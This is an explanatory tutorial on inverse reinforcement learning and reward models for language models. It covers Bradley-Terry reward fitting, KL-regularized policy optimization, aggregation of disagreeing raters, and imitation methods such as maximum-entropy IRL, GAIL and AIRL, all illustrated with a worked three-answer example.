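# Inverse reinforcement learning and reward models for evaluating language model outputs

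## Scoring a language model's answers as a reinforcement learning problem

A language model takes a text, called the prompt, and assigns a probability to every possible continuation. It samples from those probabilities, so it can produce many answers to one prompt, some better than others. A reward model is a second model that scores each answer, with higher scores for better answers. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers mostly infer the scores from what people choose or write. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a field more than two decades older than today's chatbots, studies how to infer a reward from behavior.

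The best-known application to language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps: training a model that can follow a user's questions, collecting human preferences and fitting a reward model to them, and optimizing the language model against that reward model. Lambert credits RLHF with the success of ChatGPT, though it is now one part of a longer training process.

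The running example is the prompt "What color is a sunset on Mars?" with three possible answers. Answer A is short and correct (blue, near the Sun). Answer B contains the same fact inside a paragraph of padding. Answer C is confident and wrong (deep red, because of the dust). A real model could write countless other answers, but using only three simplifies the arithmetic.

### Text generation as a decision process

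In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent acts step by step and tries to collect as much reward as it can. RL usually describes a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the next state, and a reward function. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as an MDP. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the transition appends that token to the text. If the model picks "Blue" after the Mars question, the new state is the question followed by "Blue". Generation continues until the model picks an end marker or reaches a length limit.

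In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule that gives each action its probability in each state. Here, the policy is the language model. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so we can say that a model gives answer A with probability 0.2.

In text generation, the difficulty lies in the missing reward, which is unusual for an RL task. A robot usually has to discover what its movements will do, whereas the transition rule for text is deterministic and known in advance. A Go program can count the board at the end of a game, but nothing in the text of answer A marks it as better than answer C. Sun and van der Schaar therefore call text generation an MDP without a reward function. They include mathematics, arguing that no oracle for mathematical truth exists and the reward must still come from data. That argument seems weak for problems with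 a known result, since matching the result already provides a usable reward. But most questions people ask a language model have no such result.

Suppose someone supplies rewards of 2 for A, 1 for B and -1 for C. RL algorithms maximize the return, which is the sum of the rewards collected along the way, with later rewards multiplied by a discount factor. Most methods for text attach one reward to the finished answer, so without discounting the return equals that reward. Sun and van der Schaar point out that with a discount factor of 1, a correct answer of 300,000 tokens is worth as much as a correct answer of 300, while any lower factor makes the shorter answer worth more.

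### From behavior back to reward

Ng and Russell (2000) gave the inverse problem its standard form in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which is to extract the reward function of an MDP from observed, optimal behavior. They saw two uses for this: a machine might acquire a skill by inferring what an expert is aiming at, and a scientist might find out what a natural system is optimizing. Two of their three algorithms assume that the observer knows the expert's entire policy. The third needs only a finite set of observed trajectories (sequences of states and actions), which is closer to what is available in practice. Because many rewards fit the same behavior, including a reward of zero everywhere, all three algorithms prefer rewards that separate the expert's policy as widely as possible from worse policies.

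Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) copies the expert's behavior directly by training the model to reproduce example answers token by token. IRL instead infers a reward such that a policy that maximizes it will behave like the expert. Inferring a reward is worthwhile if the reward carries over to new cases. A copied policy can only produce its own answers, while a reward can also score answers the expert never wrote, including those from a different model. Lambert draws a related contrast between SFT, which adjusts the model one token at a time toward a specific response, and RLHF, which works on whole responses and whose training signal also covers the kinds of response to avoid.

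### The noisily rational chooser

Ng and Russell assumed optimal behavior, but a rater who prefers A to B will sometimes click on B. Most methods for learning rewards allow for this by assuming that a person picks each option with probability proportional to exp(reward). In this model, a person who sees all three Mars answers picks A about 71% of the time, B 26% and C 4%. A person who sees only A and B picks A 73% of the time, and one who sees only A and C picks A 95% of the time. As the difference in reward between two answers grows, the choice goes from nearly a coin flip to nearly certain.

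Researchers call such a person Boltzmann-rational, after the distribution in physics, and *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) traces the model to Luce's work of 1959. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that it becomes the Bradley-Terry model when there are two options, and most reward models are based on this form. A rationality parameter usually multiplies the reward inside the exponential. When it is zero, the person chooses at random, and as it grows, the probability that they choose the best option approaches one.

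*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) applies this assumption to different kinds of human feedback by treating each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options. The set is explicit in a comparison, where it contains the two answers on the screen, and implicit in a demonstration, where it contains every answer the person could have written. A demonstration therefore carries more information than a comparison, but only if the analyst assumes the right set. If the writer never thought of a better answer, the method will wrongly count that answer as rejected. Jeon and colleagues also justify the exponential form by showing that, among all patterns of choice whose average reward is within some fixed distance of the best, it has the highest entropy, which means that it assumes the least beyond that condition.

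Under this formula, the ratio between the chances of picking A and B doesn't depend on which other answers are available. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists this property among the formula's theoretical attractions, but it has odd consequences. If a fourth answer is added that is nearly identical to B and has the same reward, the predicted share of A drops from 71% to 56%. It's hard to see why a person who likes short answers should pick them less often because the padded one now appears twice.

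Bias is the more serious worry for language models. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes Boltzmann rationality as the standard model, and points out that a fixed rationality parameter treats every departure from the true reward as uniform random noise. Suppose raters are impressed by length and usually pick B over A because it is longer. The inferred reward will then rank B above A, and more data of the same kind would only make this mistaken estimate more precise. No single value of the parameter can reverse the order, because the parameter only scales the gaps between rewards.

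### What a score is for, and where it comes from

The simplest use of a score is to rank candidates. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. The language model doesn't change. If it gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, a single sample has an average reward of 0.6. The best of two samples averages 1.18, the best of four 1.57 and the best of eight 1.83, so each doubling of computation adds less reward than the one before. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) describes this tradeoff between reward and computation in general terms.

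Developers also use scores to train the policy, so that good answers become more probable and one sample is enough. They also compare models by averaging the scores of each model's answers to the same prompts. A reward model that suits one purpose may not suit another. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks all answers correctly is always optimal for best-of-N, but can do worse than a less accurate one for training a policy.

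A score can be based on comparisons between answers, demonstrations of good answers, or explicit criteria. In practice, most scores are based on comparisons, because people find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an excellent one. Sun and van der Schaar add that asking users for ideal answers at scale would be prohibitively expensive.

Four positions on how to get the score have grown up around these kinds of evidence:

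- Fit a separate reward model to human comparisons, as RLHF does.
- Use IRL in its original sense, and infer the reward from demonstrations alone.
- Compute the score from the language model's own probabilities, with no separate reward model; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, made the best-known case for this.
- Give up on learning a hidden reward, and use programs that check the answer, written rubrics, or other language models that act as judges.

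### Training a policy without letting it stray

If the reward were perfect, the best policy would be obvious: always give the answer with the highest reward. Learned rewards aren't perfect, and a reward model is only reliable on the sort of answers it has seen. So the usual objective includes a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, normally the SFT model from which the optimization starts. The penalty is the KL divergence, which *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) writes out as an average: sample answers from the new policy, and for each take the logarithm of its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference. The result is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. For a prompt $x$ and answers $y$, the policy $\pi$ should maximize

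$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the price of straying. (Many papers also write $\beta$ for the rationality parameter of the previous pages, which is a different quantity.) Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

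This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward / $\beta$). Dividing by $Z(x)$, the sum of those products over all answers, makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting the definition of $\pi^*$ into the objective and rearranging gives $\beta \log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The divergence can't be negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), control theorists had this result in the 2000s, with Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, and language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

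For the Mars prompt, take the probabilities from the best-of-N example as the reference policy and set $\beta$ to 1:

| Answer | Reward | Reference probability | exp(reward) | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (short, correct) | 2 | 0.2 | 7.39 | 1.48 | 0.50 |
| B (padded, correct) | 1 | 0.5 | 2.72 | 1.36 | 0.46 |
| C (confident, wrong) | -1 | 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

The products add up to 2.95, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The wrong answer's probability falls close to zero. The padded answer's probability falls only from 0.50 to 0.46, even though A has twice its reward, because the reference policy already gave it a high probability. The average reward rises from 0.6 to 1.43 with a KL penalty of 0.35, for a net value of 1.08. A policy that always gave answer A would earn the full reward of 2 but incur a KL penalty of 1.61, so its net value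 would be 0.39, below the reference policy's 0.6.

The value of $\beta$ controls how far the rewards can shift the policy from the reference policy. At $\beta = 5$, the probabilities are about 0.26, 0.53 and 0.21, close to the reference probabilities. At $\beta = 0.5$, they are about 0.75, 0.25 and less than 0.01. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that as $\beta$ approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-reward answers among those the reference policy can produce. At every $\beta$, an answer with a reference probability of zero stays at zero, however high its reward.

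The calculation fits in a table when there are three answers, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ sequences of just 20 tokens, and $Z(x)$ is a sum over all of them. Nobody can compute that sum exactly, so developers use RL algorithms such as PPO and GRPO to approximate the solution by sampling answers, scoring them and adjusting the policy slightly.

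## Learning the score from human comparisons

Many people who couldn't write a good summary of a court judgment can still tell which of two summaries is better. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used such comparisons to train agents on tasks that people can recognize when done well but can't demonstrate, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a body nothing like a human one. IRL from demonstrations doesn't work for these tasks because nobody can supply the demonstrations. They also found that people are more consistent when they compare than when they give absolute scores. A rater might give answer A 8 out of 10 on Monday and 6 on Tuesday, yet prefer it to answer B on both days.

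Training on demonstrations has other weaknesses. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out that SFT doesn't distinguish important errors, such as inventing a fact, from unimportant ones, such as choosing a different synonym. SFT also trains the model to imitate every example, including the poor ones.

### From choices to a loss function

With only A and B on the screen, the formula for the noisily rational chooser gives

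$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

where dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by $e^{r_A}$ gives the second, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. This is the Bradley-Terry model. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

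To learn the rewards, a developer looks for the values that make the recorded choices most probable. If the choices are independent, their joint probability is a product. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign turns it into something to minimize:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\left(r_\theta(x_i, y_i^{w}) - r_\theta(x_i, y_i^{l})\right)$$

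Here $x_i$ is a prompt, $y_i^{w}$ the answer that the rater preferred, $y_i^{l}$ the other answer, and $\theta$ the adjustable parameters of the reward model. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. With rewards of 2, 1 and -1 for the Mars answers, single choices contribute the following:

| Rater's choice | Reward gap | Predicted chance of this choice | Loss |
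|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| B over C | 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| A over C | 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| B over A | -1 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| C over A | -3 | 0.05 | 3.05 |

During training, each comparison pushes the chosen output's score up and the other's down, with a force of one minus the predicted chance of that choice. The force is largest when the model has the pair in the wrong order, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes it as largest when the two scores are close. If the model predicts a 95% preference for A over C, a single click on C pushes with a force of 0.95, so a few careless clicks can have a lot of influence. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time. This lowers the predicted preference for A over C from 95% to 91%, and no predicted preference can exceed 95%, however large the gap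 between the scores.

The same formula can be used to estimate rewards from choices. If 73 of 100 raters pick A over B, the best-fitting gap between their rewards is log(73/27), or about 1. If 95 of 100 pick A over C, the gap is log(95/5), or about 3. The gap between B and C must then be about 2, so even without any direct comparisons of B and C, the model predicts that 88% of raters would pick B.

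Fitting the loss counts as a form of IRL in which the observed agent is the rater. The rater's only action is to click on one of two answers, and the developer infers the reward that would make those clicks noisy attempts to pick the better one. Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a special case of cooperative IRL, a framework in which a human and a robot both work to maximize the human's reward. In their version, the human can only state preferences. Sun and van der Schaar define IRL more narrowly and class RLHF as preference-based RL. In their classification, preference-based RL and inverse RL both learn a missing reward, but the first learns it from preferences and the second from a record of behavior. The label matters less than the practical difference, which is that the language model, rather than an expert, writes the answers being compared, so nobody has to write a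 good one.

### Building the reward model

Developers usually start from a pretrained language model and replace its last layer, which turns the model's internal state into probabilities for the next token. The new linear layer turns the internal state at the final token into a single number. By then the network has processed the prompt and the whole answer, so the number can depend on anything in either. Scoring an answer takes one pass through the network. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* reports that reward models range from 350 million to 70 billion parameters and that larger ones generally do better on new cases.

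Each training example consists of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. The same network scores both answers, and the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to every score would not change the loss, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set it by shifting the scores so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged zero. For the same reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* advises developers to judge a reward model by its accuracy on unseen pairs, its calibration and its effect on later training, and not to read a raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

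Stiennon and colleagues used the trained reward model to train a policy with PPO. The reward was the model's score for the whole summary minus a KL penalty.

### The early experiments

Christiano and colleagues ran their experiments on simulated robots and Atari games, not text. Raters watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to pick the better clip. The agent kept training on the current estimate of the reward while the raters worked. On the simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Atari was harder. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, the agents learned a good deal on most of the seven games, but they never got past the first level of Qbert. Christiano and colleagues also used 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged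 robot to do backflips, a task for which no reward function existed.

Christiano and colleagues also tested reward models fitted to comparisons against ones fitted to numerical scores. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, while neither was consistently ahead on Atari. Because the scores came from the true reward and not from people, the result shows that comparisons can be easier to fit when the scale of the rewards varies. It doesn't show whether people are more consistent when they compare than when they score.

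Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summarizing Reddit posts. They collected 64,832 comparisons, trained the raters closely, and checked how often they agreed with researchers. Raters agreed with researchers on 77% of pairs, while researchers agreed with each other on 73%. Raters preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained on this feedback to the original human summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model about ten times larger. Part of the advantage came from the trained policies' longer summaries, but after a correction for length, raters still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human ones about 65% of the time. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1%, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8%.

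These results are weaker evidence against demonstrations than they seem. The demonstrations were summaries that Reddit users wrote for their own posts, while the comparisons took thousands of hours of supervised, paid work. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations. They showed that careful comparisons beat casual demonstrations, but nobody compared the two at equal cost.

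*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method from one task to the varied prompts that OpenAI's customers submitted. Forty contractors wrote demonstrations and ranked model outputs. Ranking is efficient because ordering four answers gives six pairwise comparisons. Training used about 13,000 prompts for supervised learning, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Raters preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter model, InstructGPT, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time.

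InstructGPT learned from both demonstrations and comparisons, so its win over GPT-3 doesn't isolate the contribution of either. Its 73% win rate against the supervised baseline, which learned only from demonstrations, is a better measure of what the comparisons added. Contractors who produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who did, which suggests that the model didn't overfit to particular raters. However, Ouyang and colleagues say they matched the model to a specific group of people, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not to human values in general.

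### How developers train a strong reward model now

The loss function has barely changed since then, but the datasets have grown much larger. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million comparisons, mostly from public datasets, and kept 26 million. They trained eight reward models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on these, using only the Bradley-Terry loss, and the best outscored every earlier open reward model on seven benchmarks. *Open Rubric System* (February 2026) still called this kind of model the standard source of reward in RLHF and listed Skywork-Reward-V2 among the strong baselines.

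Liu and colleagues put most of their work into deciding which labels to trust. In the first stage, human annotators verified a small set of pairs. The team trained a reward model, tested it on the verified pairs, and searched their collection for pairs similar to the ones it got wrong. Other language models then labeled those pairs, with comparable human-verified examples in their prompts. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs. The second stage used no human annotators. Pairs stayed in if their existing label matched the reward model's preference, and the language models judged the rest. A further filter used a second reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs.

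Their tests on an early version of the dataset suggest that this effort was necessary. Training on another 12 million unfiltered comparisons did not improve their initial model, but about 290,000 filtered ones were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to outperform the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Reversing the labels of pairs they had discarded and adding them back also improved results.

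In one experiment, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also had notes on what a good answer to that prompt should contain, and 3.2 when they had search engines and other tools as well. So the claim that people judge better than they write needs a qualification, because judges, like writers, have to look up facts they don't know. Someone who believes that Martian sunsets are red will pick answer C unless they check.

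### When only the order matters

Liu and colleagues also compared several reward models built on the same 27-billion-parameter base model. They found that the variants with modified loss functions did worse on average than the one with the unmodified loss, but caution that they tested only one model family. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) ask whether the Bradley-Terry form is necessary.

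The model was first used to rank players who each play many matches. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, 130 models took part in 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 each. In reward modeling, each answer is typically compared with one other answer, once. Ranking N players separately takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons, but a typical reward-modeling dataset with N answers has only N/2. The method can still work because the network computes scores from features of the text, so a comparison between two answers about Mars also affects the scores of similar answers about Venus. Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons and a sufficiently smooth true reward, the learned reward differences converge to the true ones.

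They then argue that this is more than many uses require. To pick the best of N answers, a reward model only has to put them in the right order, a property that Sun and colleagues call order consistency. They propose a simpler method that has it. Split every pair, label each answer as a winner or a loser, train an ordinary classifier to predict the label from the prompt and the answer, and use the classifier's log-odds as the score. If the three Mars answers meet equally often and raters follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the results are:

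| Answer | True reward | Average win rate | Classifier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.84 | 1.67 |
| B | 1 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| C | -1 | 0.08 | -2.40 |

The classifier's scores put the answers in the right order, so best-of-N picks the same answer as it would with the true rewards. But the gaps between the scores are wider, which matters when training a policy under a KL penalty, because the optimal probabilities depend on exp(reward / $\beta$). With $\beta = 1$ and the reference probabilities used earlier, the classifier's scores give a policy of 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02, where the true rewards gave 0.50, 0.46 and 0.04. A developer could correct part of this by changing $\beta$, but a transformation that preserves only the order can distort the gaps unevenly, and no single $\beta$ will undo that. The theoretical argument for the classifier is therefore strongest for choosing among finished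 answers. Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs, with six base models and two datasets, and concluded that the classifier is an effective alternative.

The classifier never uses the pairing, so the two answers needn't belong to the same prompt. Sun and colleagues show that comparing answers to different prompts could improve the labels, because such answers tend to differ more in quality. In their example, raters get about 67% of pairs right when both answers come from one model and one prompt, and 78% when the spread of quality is doubled. The proof assumes that a given difference in quality is as easy to see between prompts as within one. This seems doubtful when a person has to compare an explanation of Martian sunsets with tax advice.

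### One score for people who disagree

If 73% of raters pick A over B, every rater may slightly prefer A and sometimes pick B by mistake, or 73% may firmly prefer A while 27% firmly prefer B. The Bradley-Terry loss is identical in both cases. Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley-Terry model from the second case, where each rater always makes the same choice and the randomness comes from differences between raters. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) adds that a label records which answer won, but not which quality decided the matter or how much it counted.

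Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, work out what the fitted score means when raters differ. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. Their main theorem concerns the Borda count, which is the average probability that raters prefer an answer to the other available answers. If the data covers all pairs equally and the reward model is flexible enough, it ranks answers in exactly the order of their Borda counts. (The classifier's average win rates in the table above are Borda counts too.)

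This can rank the majority's preferred answer second. Suppose three of every five raters rank the Mars answers A, B, C. The other two rank them B, C, A because they want an explanation and A offers none. Answer A beats B and C 60% of the time each, so its Borda count is 0.6. Answer B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, so its count is 0.7, and C's is 0.2. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these choices, with C's reward set to zero, gives A a reward of about 1.24 and B about 1.55. The fitted model predicts that 42% of raters prefer A to B, when 60% do. If the data had not included C, the model would have ranked A first.

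Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that such a rule also rewards dishonesty. In this example, if the three raters who like A best claimed to prefer the wrong answer C to B, the counts would become 0.6 for A, 0.5 for C and 0.4 for B. A would win, but the reward model would also learn to rank a false answer above a true one.

The score also doesn't reflect how strongly people hold their preferences, because comparisons, though consistent, don't record this. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for college applicants, where 80% of the users come from high-income families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. If including the information lowers each of these users' utility by 1 unit and raises each other user's by 10, average utility rises by 1.2 units. But four out of five comparisons favor leaving it out, so the fitted reward for including it is about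 1.4 lower. If people could reliably give numerical ratings of utility, least-squares regression on those ratings would avoid this problem by recovering the average.

Some patterns of preference fit no score. If one rater ranks the answers A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same reward and predicts an even split on every pair. Each rater is consistent, and the cycle appears only when a developer pools their choices.

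### Keeping the disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues respond by having the model predict a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide distribution is a sign that something outside the data affects how people judge that answer. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. The method detected the conflict between the two standards. Using the distributions to lower the scores of uncertain answers also made the reward model less likely to favor answers produced by jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model past its safety training). *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also treats the score as a random quantity, and proves that the Bradley-Terry model is a special case. A distribution shows that people disagree about answer A, but a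 developer who has to choose one answer for everybody still needs a rule for weighing their judgments.

Another approach splits the reward into parts. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) represents human preferences as vectors, extracts a set of perpendicular directions from them, and uses each direction as a separate reward. One direction might correspond to brevity and another to explanation. A user who likes short answers would get a high weight on the first, and changing the weights requires no retraining. What each direction represents is still mostly guesswork. The method produces 2,048 or 4,096 rewards, and the researchers haven't examined each one, so they can't say whether the last hundred capture subtle preferences or noise.

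The most direct remedy is a personal reward model, which either takes the rater's identity as an input or learns separate parameters for each person. In the Mars example, it would rank A first for three raters and B first for the other two. It would remove the three-person cycle, but it can't remove a cycle within one person's preferences. It also needs data from every user, and few people will label hundreds of pairs for a chatbot, so a small set of adjustable weights is more practical than a separate model for each person. Personalization also treats every disagreement as a matter of taste, so a user who wrongly thinks that Martian sunsets are red would get a reward model that prefers answer C.

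## Inverse reinforcement learning from examples of good answers

All the methods in the previous section need someone to compare answers. Many organizations have no comparisons but plenty of good answers, such as transcripts from experienced support staff, doctors' notes, or popular replies on Stack Exchange. Developers usually use these demonstrations only for SFT. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, argue that demonstrations could replace comparisons altogether. Comparisons are expensive to collect, and they are noisy when one model wrote both answers. Turning them into scores requires an assumption such as Bradley-Terry, and private data can't always be sent to outside annotators. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, add that SFT doesn't give developers an explicit reward to inspect or optimize.

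A demonstration has no losing answer to compare it with, so IRL methods sample the language model's answers to the same prompts. They then look for a reward under which the expert's answers score higher than the model's.

### Matching the expert's averages

Abbeel and Ng proposed the simplest version in 2004. It describes each answer by a few measurable features and assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of them. For the Mars prompt, the features might be whether the answer is correct and whether it is padded. If an expert writes the short answer A 80% of the time and the padded answer B 20% of the time, the expert's averages are 1.0 for correctness and 0.2 for padding. The model, which writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, averages 0.7 for correctness and 0.5 for padding.

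The algorithm finds the weights that give the expert the largest advantage, with the squares of the weights adding up to at most one. In this example, the weights are about 0.71 for correctness and -0.71 for padding, and the expert's advantage is 0.42. The model trains on this reward, and the algorithm compares the averages again. The first reward gives A a score of 0.71 but gives zero to both B, which is padded, and C, which is wrong. If the model learns to always write A, it pads less than the expert does, and the next reward gives padding a positive weight. The process converges when the model writes A and B in the expert's proportions.

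As Wiliński and colleagues explain, the expert's largest possible advantage over the model equals the distance between their average feature values. Once the averages match, the model does as well as the expert under every weighted sum of these features. This guarantee doesn't cover qualities the features leave out, so a model could match the expert on correctness and padding and still be rude.

### Maximum entropy

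Many different distributions can match the expert's averages. Suppose correctness is the only feature and the expert is right 90% of the time. The model must write C, the wrong answer, 10% of the time, but it could divide the other 90% between A and B in any way. Maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, chooses the most even distribution that matches the averages, which is 45% A, 45% B and 10% C. As with the noisily rational chooser, the probabilities are proportional to exp(reward), here with a reward of about 1.5 for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one.

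With a language model, it makes sense to start from the reference policy instead of an even distribution. The model's best policy is then the formula from the first section, the reference probability times exp(reward / $\beta$), and the developer looks for the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable under that policy. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, and Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, both use this formulation. The direction in which to adjust the reward's parameters $\phi$ is

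$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{expert}}\left[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\right]\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the best policy under the current reward. Each step raises the scores of the expert's answers and lowers the scores of the model's own. Nobody has to compute the sum $Z(x)$ over all possible answers, because samples from the model take its place.

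Suppose the expert writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.50, 0.46 and 0.04, the best policy that the first section computed from rewards of 2, 1 and -1. At the start, the adjustment pushes A's score up with a force of 0.30, B's down with 0.04 and C's down with 0.26. The adjustment stops when the model's probabilities equal the expert's. By then A scores about 1 more than B, and B about 2 more than C, as in the original rewards. The method recovers these gaps so closely because the imaginary expert follows the formula exactly. A real expert wouldn't, because they never started from the model's reference policy.

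### A discriminator as the reward

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), introduced by Ho and Ermon in 2016, turns the search for a reward into a classification problem. A second model, the discriminator, takes answers from both the expert and the model being trained, and estimates the probability $D$ that each answer came from the expert. The model receives a higher reward for answers with a higher $D$. The discriminator then trains on the model's new answers, and the two models continue to train in turn.

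For a given prompt, the best possible discriminator outputs the expert's probability of an answer divided by the sum of the expert's and the model's probabilities. Its log-odds, $\log D - \log(1-D)$, then equal the logarithm of the expert's probability divided by the model's:

| Answer | Expert | Model | $D$ | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (short, correct) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| B (padded, correct) | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.48 | -0.08 |
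| C (confident, wrong) | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.12 | -2.01 |

The gaps between the log-odds are again about 1 and 2, so a perfect discriminator and maximum-entropy IRL agree when the model being compared is the reference policy. The padded answer gets a slightly negative score because the model writes it a little more often than the expert does.

Once the model writes like the expert, the discriminator can't distinguish their answers, so every answer gets log-odds of zero and the reward disappears. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), introduced by Fu and colleagues in 2017, solves this by including the model's own probability, $\pi$, in the discriminator, $D = e^{f} / (e^{f} + \pi)$. The log-odds are then $f - \log \pi$, and only $f$ has to be learned. At the end of training, a developer can keep $f$ as a score. It equals the logarithm of the expert's probability, which is about -0.69,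 -0.78 and -3.22 for the three Mars answers.

Ho and Ermon worked with individual actions, so for text the discriminator would score each token given the text before it. Most recent methods for language models score the whole answer instead.

### Two ways to be close to the expert

SFT makes the demonstrations as probable as possible. This is the same as minimizing the KL divergence from the expert to the model, usually called forward KL, which averages over the expert's answers. Sun and van der Schaar show that adversarial imitation with log-odds as the reward minimizes reverse KL, which averages over the model's answers. (GAIL's original reward, $-\log(1-D)$, minimizes the Jensen-Shannon divergence instead. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, attach the label "reverse KL" to what Sun and van der Schaar call forward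 KL.)

A model that can match the expert perfectly brings both divergences to zero, so the choice only matters when it can't. Imagine a small model that can learn only one of two policies, with the same expert as before:

| Policy | A | B | C | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Focused | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

SFT selects the spread-out policy, which gives a wrong answer 30% of the time. This is because forward KL heavily penalizes giving little probability to answers the expert often writes, and only lightly penalizes writing answers the expert rarely would. Reverse KL weights these errors the opposite way, so minimizing it selects the focused policy, which is almost never wrong but rarely gives the padded answer. This is an improvement for a factual question, but it could produce the same story every time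 someone asks for a short story.

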